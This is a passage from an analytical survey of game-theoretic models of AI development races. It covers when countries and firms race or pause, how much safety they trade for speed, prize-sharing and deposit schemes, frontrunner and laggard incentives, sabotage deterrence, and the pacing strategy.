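Under these assumptions, the kind of game depends on the value of AGI. With *D* at 20, if AGI is worth less than 1.25, waiting is best whatever the rival does. Between 1.25 and 6.25, which is exactly Tan's suicide region, the countries are in a coordination game, so they could agree to wait and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Between 6.25 and 11.25 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 11.25 both would rather race each other than wait together.

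A country may even hold back while its rival races if catastrophe would be bad enough and holding back makes it less likely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can either race or pause to make their systems safe. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A country that pauses can still win. For equal countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the model's formulas make pausing the best reply to a pausing rival if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is at least 8.9 times as bad, pausing is also the best reply to a racing rival.

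The second threshold exists because a country that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, so pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If it had no chance of winning, pausing would not reduce the risk, and the loss would cancel, as it does in Tan's model. The loss from a race also cancels in the RAND model when the rival is already racing.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology and can each stop for good. Each advance could end both firms' profits forever. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the proportional gain in profit from advancing alone equals the rate of disaster. In one example, doubling the initial risk halves the longest possible race. If the danger remains after both firms stop, they are restrained by how fast it grows, and a higher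 level of danger instead prolongs the race, because firms that already face a severe risk have less future profit to protect.

Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy is still reasonable in one respect, because a pause for safety research eventually makes deployment worthwhile. If AGI is worth 3 and *D* is 20, deploying alone becomes worthwhile once the chance of safe deployment passes 91%. If both countries can predict when this will happen, an agreement to wait may collapse before then, as in the repeated RAND game. Tan expects a sprint at the end even if each country can monitor the other perfectly. The agreement is therefore more likely to last if it also settles who may deploy once the system is safe enough and how the countries will share the benefits.

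Whether a rival will deploy regardless is also partly a question of fact. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into a race.

### Making the leader pay, or sharing the prize

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work and wants to change the payoffs instead. One proposal is a penalty that only the leader pays if its system is unsafe. In a winner-takes-all race, a penalty equal to *D* raises the trigger to the point where deployment is worth its risk to the leader. A penalty of 2*D* raises it to the point where deployment is worth its risk to both countries together, which is 11.25 in the example. (The formula in the December 2025 version mistakenly gives a required penalty of zero when the winner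 takes everything.)

Nobody could collect the penalty after an existential catastrophe. Tan would therefore make developers deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and considers the rule better suited to severe but survivable disasters. But the deposit could be smaller than Tan's formula implies. In the formula, the leader has only a 20% chance of paying the penalty, whereas a developer that deploys without a certificate is certain to lose its deposit. In the example, a deposit of 8 would therefore have the same effect as a penalty of 40.

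Tan's other proposal is to give the follower a larger share of the prize. At an even split, nobody gains by going first. To raise the trigger to 11.25, the follower's share has to be

(1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)

This is 44% in the example, and 49% if *D* is 200. A share of 30% raises the trigger only to 3.1. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share the profits from AGI. But if the winner dominates its rival as completely as Tan assumes, the rival can't enforce the promise. If leads are short and easy to close, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think, the follower would get a share without any agreement.

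Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that Tan's remedies need an authority with power over states, and none exists. Kapelko proposes a voluntary broker that would help AI developers share computing power and data, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the money on safety research. The deals would also speed up development, and Kapelko acknowledges that the scheme would backfire if too much of the research made AI more capable. The scheme also works poorly when the prize is concentrated. If the follower gets 10%, Kapelko's formula implies that the suicide region closes only once the chance of safe deployment reaches 99.4%. If the winner takes everything, the region closes only at 100%.

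### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan predicts that a limited disaster, such as a market crash caused by an AI trading system, would not slow the race by itself. Countries would raise their estimates of *D*, but *D* cancels out of the decision to race. If each country thinks its own system is safer than its rivals', a higher *D* would make them race faster. Tan thinks a disaster would help only if it led governments to adopt measures such as liability or prize-sharing.

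But a disaster can also show that AI is less safe than its developers believed, and *π* does affect the trigger. If *π* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the trigger rises modestly, from 1.25 to 2. The suicide region still becomes wider, because deployment is now worth its risk only if AGI is worth more than 22. The effect is much larger if both countries can wait. When AGI is worth 3, a country needs 21% trust before it will wait if *π* is 0.8, but only about 3% if *π* is 0.5. However, if each country blames the disaster on the other's carelessness, each will have more reason to deploy first.

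## How much safety competitors give up for speed

In most of the games so far, a country either races or paces, but real developers choose how much safety to aim for. For example, a company can test a new model for two weeks or six months. Delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Armstrong and colleagues built an early model of this choice, and much of the later work starts from it.

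### How the winner's lead determines its safety

In the model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. Here *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals, where 0 means it doesn't care who wins and 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

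Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is its payoff from winning. Losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

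The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or total safety if its lead is at least *e*.

For example, let the two best teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution. But if the runner-up's capability rises to 0.7, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1 at an enmity of 1.

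In all these cases the teams give up safety, but the more capable one wins, just as it would if both took full precautions.

The table below shows the risk before anyone knows who is ahead, averaged over all possible capabilities. Capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, so full precautions set a team back by as much as the largest possible capability gap between two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
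|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity raises the risk in every column, and more teams usually do too. When every team knows all the capabilities, adding teams raises the risk because the best two are usually closer together. The average gap between them is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. But more teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range up to 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team seldom beats four others.

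Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, a result they call surprising. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, cuts its precautions sharply. But at an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own, because a team that knows it has a comfortable lead can take more precautions. How much rivals should know about each other therefore depends on how hostile they are.

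The model also assumes that the slightest advantage in score wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. If customers or armies can do nearly as well with the second-best system, competitors have less reason to give up safety for speed.

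### Giving away part of the prize

Governments can't do much about the gap between the best two teams, but they may be able to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the model. In the version O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, the winner gives a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes, not to its rivals. The clause makes winning less valuable, and it makes losing less bad because the loser also values some of those causes.

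If the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize, enmity falls to

*e*(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τw*)

Here *w* measures how bad the firms consider the donation, where 0 means it is as good as keeping the money and 1 means it is as bad as a disaster. Suppose the lead is 0.3, enmity is 1, the firms pledge half the prize, and *w* is 0.2. Enmity then falls to 0.56, the winner's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.54, and the risk of disaster drops from 70% to 46%.

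Under this clause, the leader gives away half its prize, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.30 to 0.49 because it is much more likely to have a prize to share. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0 to 0.22. A leader with a lead of more than 0.9 would lose by signing, since it could already take nearly all the precautions it wanted, so the clause is easier to agree on before anyone has a commanding lead.

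Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm risks giving money away alone. In their model, firms rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The researchers are less sure that the winner would pay, and Tan's plan for sharing the prize has the same weakness.

### Dividing a fixed budget between speed and safety

In Armstrong's model, teams affect who wins but not when. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms can also bring AGI forward. Each firm divides a fixed budget between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm.

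In a simplified version of the model with illustrative numbers, a safe AGI gives the firm that builds it a payoff of 1, and doom gives every firm a payoff of −1. The chance of doom equals the share of the builder's budget spent on speed. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm with a standard budget that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average to build AGI.

Dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. The chance of doom is 21% if one firm has two standard budgets, 24% if two firms have one each, and 26% if five firms share the same total. Spending shifts because a firm with more rivals is less likely to win the prize later if it holds back now, and because it ignores the harm that its haste does to the others.

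With three firms, each firm's expected payoff from AGI is zero. The chance of doom is 25%, which leaves a 75% chance that one of the firms wins the prize. Each firm has a one-third chance of being that winner, so its expected gain is 0.25, equal to its expected loss from doom. With more than three firms, each expects to lose when AGI arrives, and with five firms on standard budgets the expected loss is 0.12 each.

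They still race because, as in Tan's model, stopping wouldn't protect them from a rival's AGI. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, said in an article from her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The article suggests this is why some AI company heads call for regulation while spending billions on the race. Rules that bind everyone would relieve them of the pressure to keep up.

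Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the same critical number of firms. In the example, multiplying every budget by ten lowers the risk from 24% to 21% with two firms and raises it from 27% to 28% with five. When firms expect to gain from AGI on average, larger budgets bring that gain closer, so a firm has more to lose by acting recklessly and can wait for a better chance. If they expect to lose from AGI, larger budgets bring the loss closer and give each firm more reason to try to build it first. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are very few firms.

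In the model, a firm also has a reason to promise restraint. If it convincingly commits to developing more slowly and safely, its rivals face less danger from it and have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too. All of them can end up better off, including the firm that committed.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives less reason for optimism. In its model, each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. In its illustrative baseline, three racing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two labs and 81% with four.

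When one lab in this model slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is large enough. With *N* labs, the prize has to be more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that a lab keeps whether it wins or loses, and if it is smaller than that, the rivals speed up. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs the prize has to be more than three times that value, and with four more than eight times. A lab that promises to slow down is therefore more likely to get the same response from a single rival than from several.

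Even when rivals slow down, they may not slow down enough. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if all three cut their capability research to almost nothing.

### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Making a technology safer can lead competitors to deploy it sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. At any point, a state can wait, deploy a limited version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

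The steepness of this trade-off depends on how much more dangerous the powerful version is than the limited one. In one example, one state starts ahead, the limited version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and losing the competition is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back, and they use the limited version only if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have.

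Suppose researchers reduce the danger of the powerful version from 22% to 16%, and the example's other numbers stay the same. The risk of disaster over the whole race rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements lower that risk, because the states are already deploying the powerful version and can't become more reckless. Safety improvements start to help sooner between bitter enemies, who deploy even dangerous technology.

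In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs respond to safety improvements by pushing capabilities harder, but this offsets only part of the benefit. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. Because they develop faster, it falls only to 66%. Forcing every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk to 54%, even though the labs also raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%.

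In Armstrong's model, by contrast, the race becomes safer when precautions slow developers less. If they slow developers half as much, the winner's safety in the worked example doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The models give different results because they describe different improvements. Developers take more precautions when testing is faster, but they may rush more when a safeguard makes an untested system less dangerous. Governments that fund safety research have reason to prefer improvements that reduce delay, such as faster tests, when they expect a close race.

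### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether cheaper computing power makes developers safer. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. Better performance may also make a system harder to keep safe.

Let *α* be how quickly safety improves with the compute spent on it, *β* how quickly performance improves with compute, and *θ* how much each gain in performance sets safety back. For identical developers, a higher price of compute makes the outcome safer only if

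*θ* > *α*/*β*

To see why, suppose a developer doubles its compute and divides it in the same proportions as before. This multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 to the power *α* − *θβ*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, doubling its compute lowers that chance to 77% when *θ* is 1.5 and raises it to 83% when *θ* is 0.5. A tax on compute therefore makes sense in this model only if safety falls behind as systems grow.

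Subsidizing a single developer can also reduce the risk of disaster, but the subsidy may have to be very large. With a large enough cost advantage, the developer can win easily and spend the rest of its compute on safety, and the risk approaches zero. A small subsidy can increase the risk. Even helping a somewhat more cautious developer often does so because, as Jensen and colleagues explain, its rivals may cut corners to keep up, and it may be unable to make up for their carelessness.

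The paper presents these conclusions as regularities rather than proofs because they come from solving the model for many sets of numbers. The result for large subsidies assumes that the favoured developer has no reason to hurry once its rivals have fallen behind. A company that wants powerful AI soon for its own sake might spend the subsidy on going faster.

### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how careful and careless habits spread through an industry. Developers compete in pairs over several rounds, and over time they copy whatever earns the most. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless one skips them and moves at speed *s*, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. The first to finish wins a large prize, and both can earn money from sales along the way. Later researchers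 have used a version of this model in experiments.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than sales. Two careless developers finish sooner than two careful ones, and Han and colleagues count a prize won in half the time as worth twice as much. On this measure, careful development is better for the developers as a group if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Careful development spreads without regulation only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

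If skipping precautions makes development 50% faster, the value of regulation depends on the risk that this causes a setback. When the risk is below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules would hold back useful innovation. Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if all were careful, but skipping precautions spreads, so regulation helps. Above 78%, the danger of a setback is enough to keep them careful.

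The lower threshold depends heavily on how the model counts speed. If the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives, two careless developers gain nothing by finishing early, and the pair does better being careful at any risk above zero. Carelessness still spreads unless the risk, *p*, is above 67%. So for a prize that can be won only once, such as being first to AGI, regulation would help at any risk up to 67%. The model's measure of welfare includes only the developers' earnings, so harm to the public would be another reason to regulate.

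In a very long race, sales matter more than the distant prize, and customers can punish carelessness. Suppose a round of sales is worth 4, precautions cost 1, *p* is 20%, and customers discover careless work half the time and refuse to buy it. Two careful developers earn 1 each per round, while two careless ones earn 1.2 each. Careful habits still spread, because a developer earns more by being careful whether its rival is careful or careless. A careful developer gets all the sales whenever customers discover that its rival is careless. Han and colleagues think that policy should encourage more risk-taking in such cases, although this again leaves out the harm careless products do to their users.

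A government rule can therefore be useful in a race that lasts a few years but unnecessary in one that lasts decades. Developers may disagree about how long the race will last, and a developer that expects AGI soon has little reason to care about losing a few customers before then.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) ran the same model on networks in which a few firms compete with many others while most compete with only a few. Carelessness was much less common in these networks than when every firm competed with every other, which reduced the need for regulation. Such networks may describe the wider AI industry, but the handful of companies at the frontier all compete with each other.

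### When safety does not cost speed

Most of these models assume that safety slows a developer down. Jensen and colleagues call this slowdown a safety tax and point out that it can be zero or even negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that performs well but isn't safe, so its maker can't win the market by neglecting safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that AI companies' spending on safety is hard to separate from their spending on product quality, and that fierce competition should lead them to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accidents.

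This can make the winner much safer. Suppose customers demand a safety level of 0.4 in Armstrong's model, so that precautions up to that level don't slow a team down. In the worked example with an enmity of 1, the winner's safety then rises from 0.3 to 0.7, because both teams take those precautions and the leader can use its whole lead to take more.

Accidents can also delay a developer more than precautions would. If skipping two months of tests carries a 30% chance of an incident that takes eight months to repair, skipping them saves two months but adds an average delay of 2.4 months. A developer that understood this would run the tests even if it cared only about speed.

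With catastrophic risks, however, a developer may get no warning from customers or smaller accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace to its source. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that leading companies neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports that they rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Competition may therefore improve the safety that customers notice while reducing precautions against disasters that have not happened yet.

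Even when precautions save time on average, a developer may skip them because it is behind. In the example with two months of tests, a developer one month behind its rival will lose if both run the tests. If it skips them and its rival doesn't, it has a 70% chance of finishing a month ahead.

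## How being ahead, level or behind changes the choice

Most of the models so far treat the competitors as equals. Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each either race to superintelligence or pause to make their systems safe, and they also work out what changes when one country is ahead.

### The frontrunner, the laggard and the cost of losing control

The model uses four numbers:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and economic strength, combined into one figure. At 0, the countries are level.
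- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where coming second is as good as coming first, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both countries. A safe win is worth 1, so a *C* of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- The uncertainty, *σ*, measures how easily luck can overturn a lead. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the countries always builds it, so *σ* affects only who wins.

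If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/*σ*</sup>)

A country that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced. They base this figure on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control.

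Suppose the rival pauses. Racing is the better reply if

(*P*<sub>race</sub> − *P*<sub>pause</sub>) · *W* > 0.15 · *P*<sub>race</sub> · (1 + *C*)

where *P*<sub>race</sub> and *P*<sub>pause</sub> are the country's chances of winning if it races and if it pauses. The left side is the value of the extra chance of winning. The right side is the expected loss from a catastrophe, which costs the winner its prize as well as *C*.

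Let *W* be 1 and *σ* be 0.1. For a level country, racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%, which gives the threshold of about 1.6 mentioned earlier. A frontrunner with a gap of 0.2 already has an 88% chance, which racing raises only to 97%. That gain isn't worth a 15% risk of losing the prize to a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe did no other harm. The laggard can more than triple its chance, from 12% to 38%, so it races unless *C* is above about 3.6.

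A frontrunner that pauses beside a racing laggard still has a 62% chance of winning, so the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 6%. A laggard that pauses beside a racing frontrunner has only a 3% chance, so the risk hardly changes. The thresholds are:

| | Either country, if level | Frontrunner, gap of 0.2 | Laggard, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival pauses | *C* above 1.6 | At any *C* | *C* above 3.6 |
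| Pauses even if its rival races | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 1.4 | *C* above 16.4 |

Depending on where *C* falls, both countries pause, both race, either of these is stable, or the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races:

| | Level | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | Both race | Both race |
| *C* = 2 | Both pause or both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| *C* = 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

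When *C* is 1 and there is a gap, the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did. But the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, so the frontrunner races too, and both end up worse off than if they had paused together. A remedy therefore has to change the laggard's choice.

When *C* is 2, level countries can agree to pause, but each needs to be 79% sure that the other will. If they race instead, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses, the laggard races and the risk is 6%. A clear lead is therefore safer than a level race but more dangerous than a successful agreement. When *C* is 5, level countries each still need to be 20% sure that the other will pause. With a gap, neither needs to trust the other, because the frontrunner pauses regardless and the laggard's best reply is to pause as well.

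Once the gap exceeds about 0.3, the frontrunner pauses at any *C*, but the laggard still races when *C* is 2, however far behind it is. If second place were worth half as much as winning, the laggard's threshold for pausing at a gap of 0.2 would fall from 3.6 to 1.3. More uncertainty also lowers the threshold, because skipping precautions then has less effect on who wins. If *σ* is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold falls to 1.6. In either case, both countries pause when *C* is 2.

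The countries in this model move only once, and they agree about the gap and about *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see the cost of losing control as rising. They point to opinion polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes founded since. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether a government that is behind would put *C* above 3.6.

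### Whether a laggard gives up or gambles

Economists who study patent races often expect a laggard to drop out. In the basic model by Fudenberg and colleagues, two firms gain experience by doing research, and the race is profitable for one firm but not for two. One firm starts slightly earlier, so if both continue, it will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a competitor. The other firm foresees that it will have to quit then, so it quits at once, even though its chance of making the discovery may be almost as good.

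This reasoning fails if the follower can become the likelier winner. This can happen when research comes in stages and the follower makes a preliminary discovery first, or when the leader learns about the follower's efforts only after a delay. As that delay shrinks to zero, a tiny lead becomes decisive again. A follower in AI may find a better training method first, and it can also hide much of its work, which gives it a reason to stay in the race.

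The effect on the leader is less clear. Harris and Vickers (1985) found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. But in their later paper, *Racing with Uncertainty*, a close rival makes the leader try harder.

Philippe Aghion and co-authors are known for the related claim that level competitors try hardest. Similarly, in a laboratory patent race in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players made the most effort, then leaders, then followers. There is weaker evidence that laggards give up. In the earlier laboratory test of *Racing with Uncertainty*, the race did not come close to a monopoly even when the gap grew.

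In both the patent models and the model by Roussel and colleagues, competition is intense when rivals are close. In Roussel's model, for example, when *C* is 1.5, level countries both race, while a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 pauses. The predictions for the laggard differ because racing and losing have different consequences in the two kinds of model. In a patent race, a firm spends money on effort whether or not it wins, and it loses nothing more if it drops out. In Roussel's model, racing reduces safety but has no other downside, and a laggard that loses may have to live under the winner's dominance.

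In Roussel's model, at a gap of 0.2 and a *C* of 2, the laggard gains about 0.09 by racing. If we add a cost of racing to the model, the laggard holds back once that cost exceeds 9% of the value of a safe win. Such a cost might well deter a company. It probably would not deter a government that expects superintelligence to decide its survival, because racing would have to cost an enormous sum to exceed 9% of such a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also found that laggards took risks with safety.

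### A lone sprint and the threat of sabotage

These models leave out the danger Katzke and Futerman raised, that a losing state might attack the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), mentioned earlier, on this threat. It argues that one country's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals because the country can dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everybody is in danger if it loses control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals will therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres.

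Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and could set off the kind of intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects. They argue that sabotage is feasible for now because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, most AI companies have poor security, and chip supply chains are fragile.

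In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three steps. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is a large risk of war between nuclear powers. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, although China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight.

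Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Three RAND researchers, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a country that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose holding back is worth 0 and a decisive lead is worth 10. If sabotage only returns the country to 0, racing is still worth 1 on average when the chance of sabotage is 90%. If the attack also does damage worth 5, the average falls to −3.5 at the same odds. To deter racing, the threat therefore has to include punishment beyond stopping the programme, which makes it more dangerous to carry out. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined racer would have to spend money on protection and might choose less provocative methods.

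It is also hard to say when a rival should strike. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that a nuclear launch is sudden and unmistakable, whereas a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states would struggle to track each other's progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's critique, *Refining MAIM* (2025), raises the possibility that a recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years, and argue that a vague line can deter. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

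A country that is behind may not dare to attack the leader. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a war over activity that looks harmless, and expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they also recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival could see that an intelligence explosion had begun.

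The danger of an attack therefore depends on how fast the gap opens. The laggard has little to fear if the gap stays small, and may not notice in time if it opens very suddenly. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China both a reason and enough time to act.

The two camps give opposite advice on protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid hardening them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants data centres dispersed, hidden and defended so that a strike would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours a more resilient AI industry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects become too secure for cyberattacks and covert sabotage to work, rivals can threaten them only with missiles. Good defences would make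 an attack less likely to succeed, but much more violent if it still came.

A frontrunner could instead try to convince its rivals that it won't use its lead to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why this is difficult. An aggressive government gives up little by making a public promise, since it can keep its word until it has the decisive advantage and then break it. Even a sincere government may change its mind, or lose office, once it has the power to dominate.

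But the promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. A rival may doubt that superintelligence would be decisive, that the United States will get there first, and that it would then threaten the rival's survival. If the rival puts each of these at 50%, it faces a 12.5% chance of all three. A promise that cuts the third probability to 25% lowers that chance to about 6%, which may be enough to prevent an attack.

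### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a long lead partly as a margin for error. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he suggests using up some of it during the intelligence explosion to do extra work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

A country that pauses while its rival races loses less of its chance of winning if it is ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing lowers that chance by 32 percentage points for a level country, 26 points for a frontrunner with a gap of 0.2, and only 6 points for one with a gap of 0.4. A lead makes a large difference only when it is well above the 0.15 that the laggard gains by racing.

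The frontrunner must also believe that its own system is dangerous. Suppose it put the risk from racing at only 2% instead of 15%, because it trusted its engineers, while racing still gave it the same extra speed. At a gap of 0.2 and a *C* of 2, it would then race even if the laggard paused. Success may encourage this confidence, so a frontrunner could be least willing to slow down when its lead is largest.

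The leader also needs to know how large its lead is. If it can't see how far behind its rival is, or fears that the rival will leapfrog it, it will want to keep some of that lead. The lead also has to belong to whoever makes the decision. An American company that is a year ahead of every Chinese developer but a month ahead of another American one can wait only a month before the other American company catches up, unless the government makes both of them wait.

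Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use a lead in this way. They say the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also note that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war, and that Washington could then either intimidate China into accepting a safety regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

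Some of these problems are smaller if the frontrunner commits early. A government could set a minimum testing period by law before anyone knows how large its lead will be, although a later government could repeal it. If rivals can verify that the frontrunner is following the rule, the delay also reassures them in a way that a promise can't, because it lets them catch up. As they do, the lead that made the extra testing possible shrinks, and they have less reason to attack.

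## Pacing: holding back while the rival does, and what each must be able to see

A frontrunner that slows down takes a risk, because it can't be sure how its rivals will respond. In most of the models so far, competitors choose once and cannot respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment, and each sees what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh use the model to find when profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

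### The pacing strategy

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (its maximum). Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Otherwise there is no danger. If that firm pauses, the danger remains until safety catches up with the systems the firm has already built.

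Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on where it stands:

- A firm that is behind its rival races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead of its rival and level with safety moves at speed *g*. If it is beyond safety, it pauses until safety or its rival catches up, sometimes after racing a little further.
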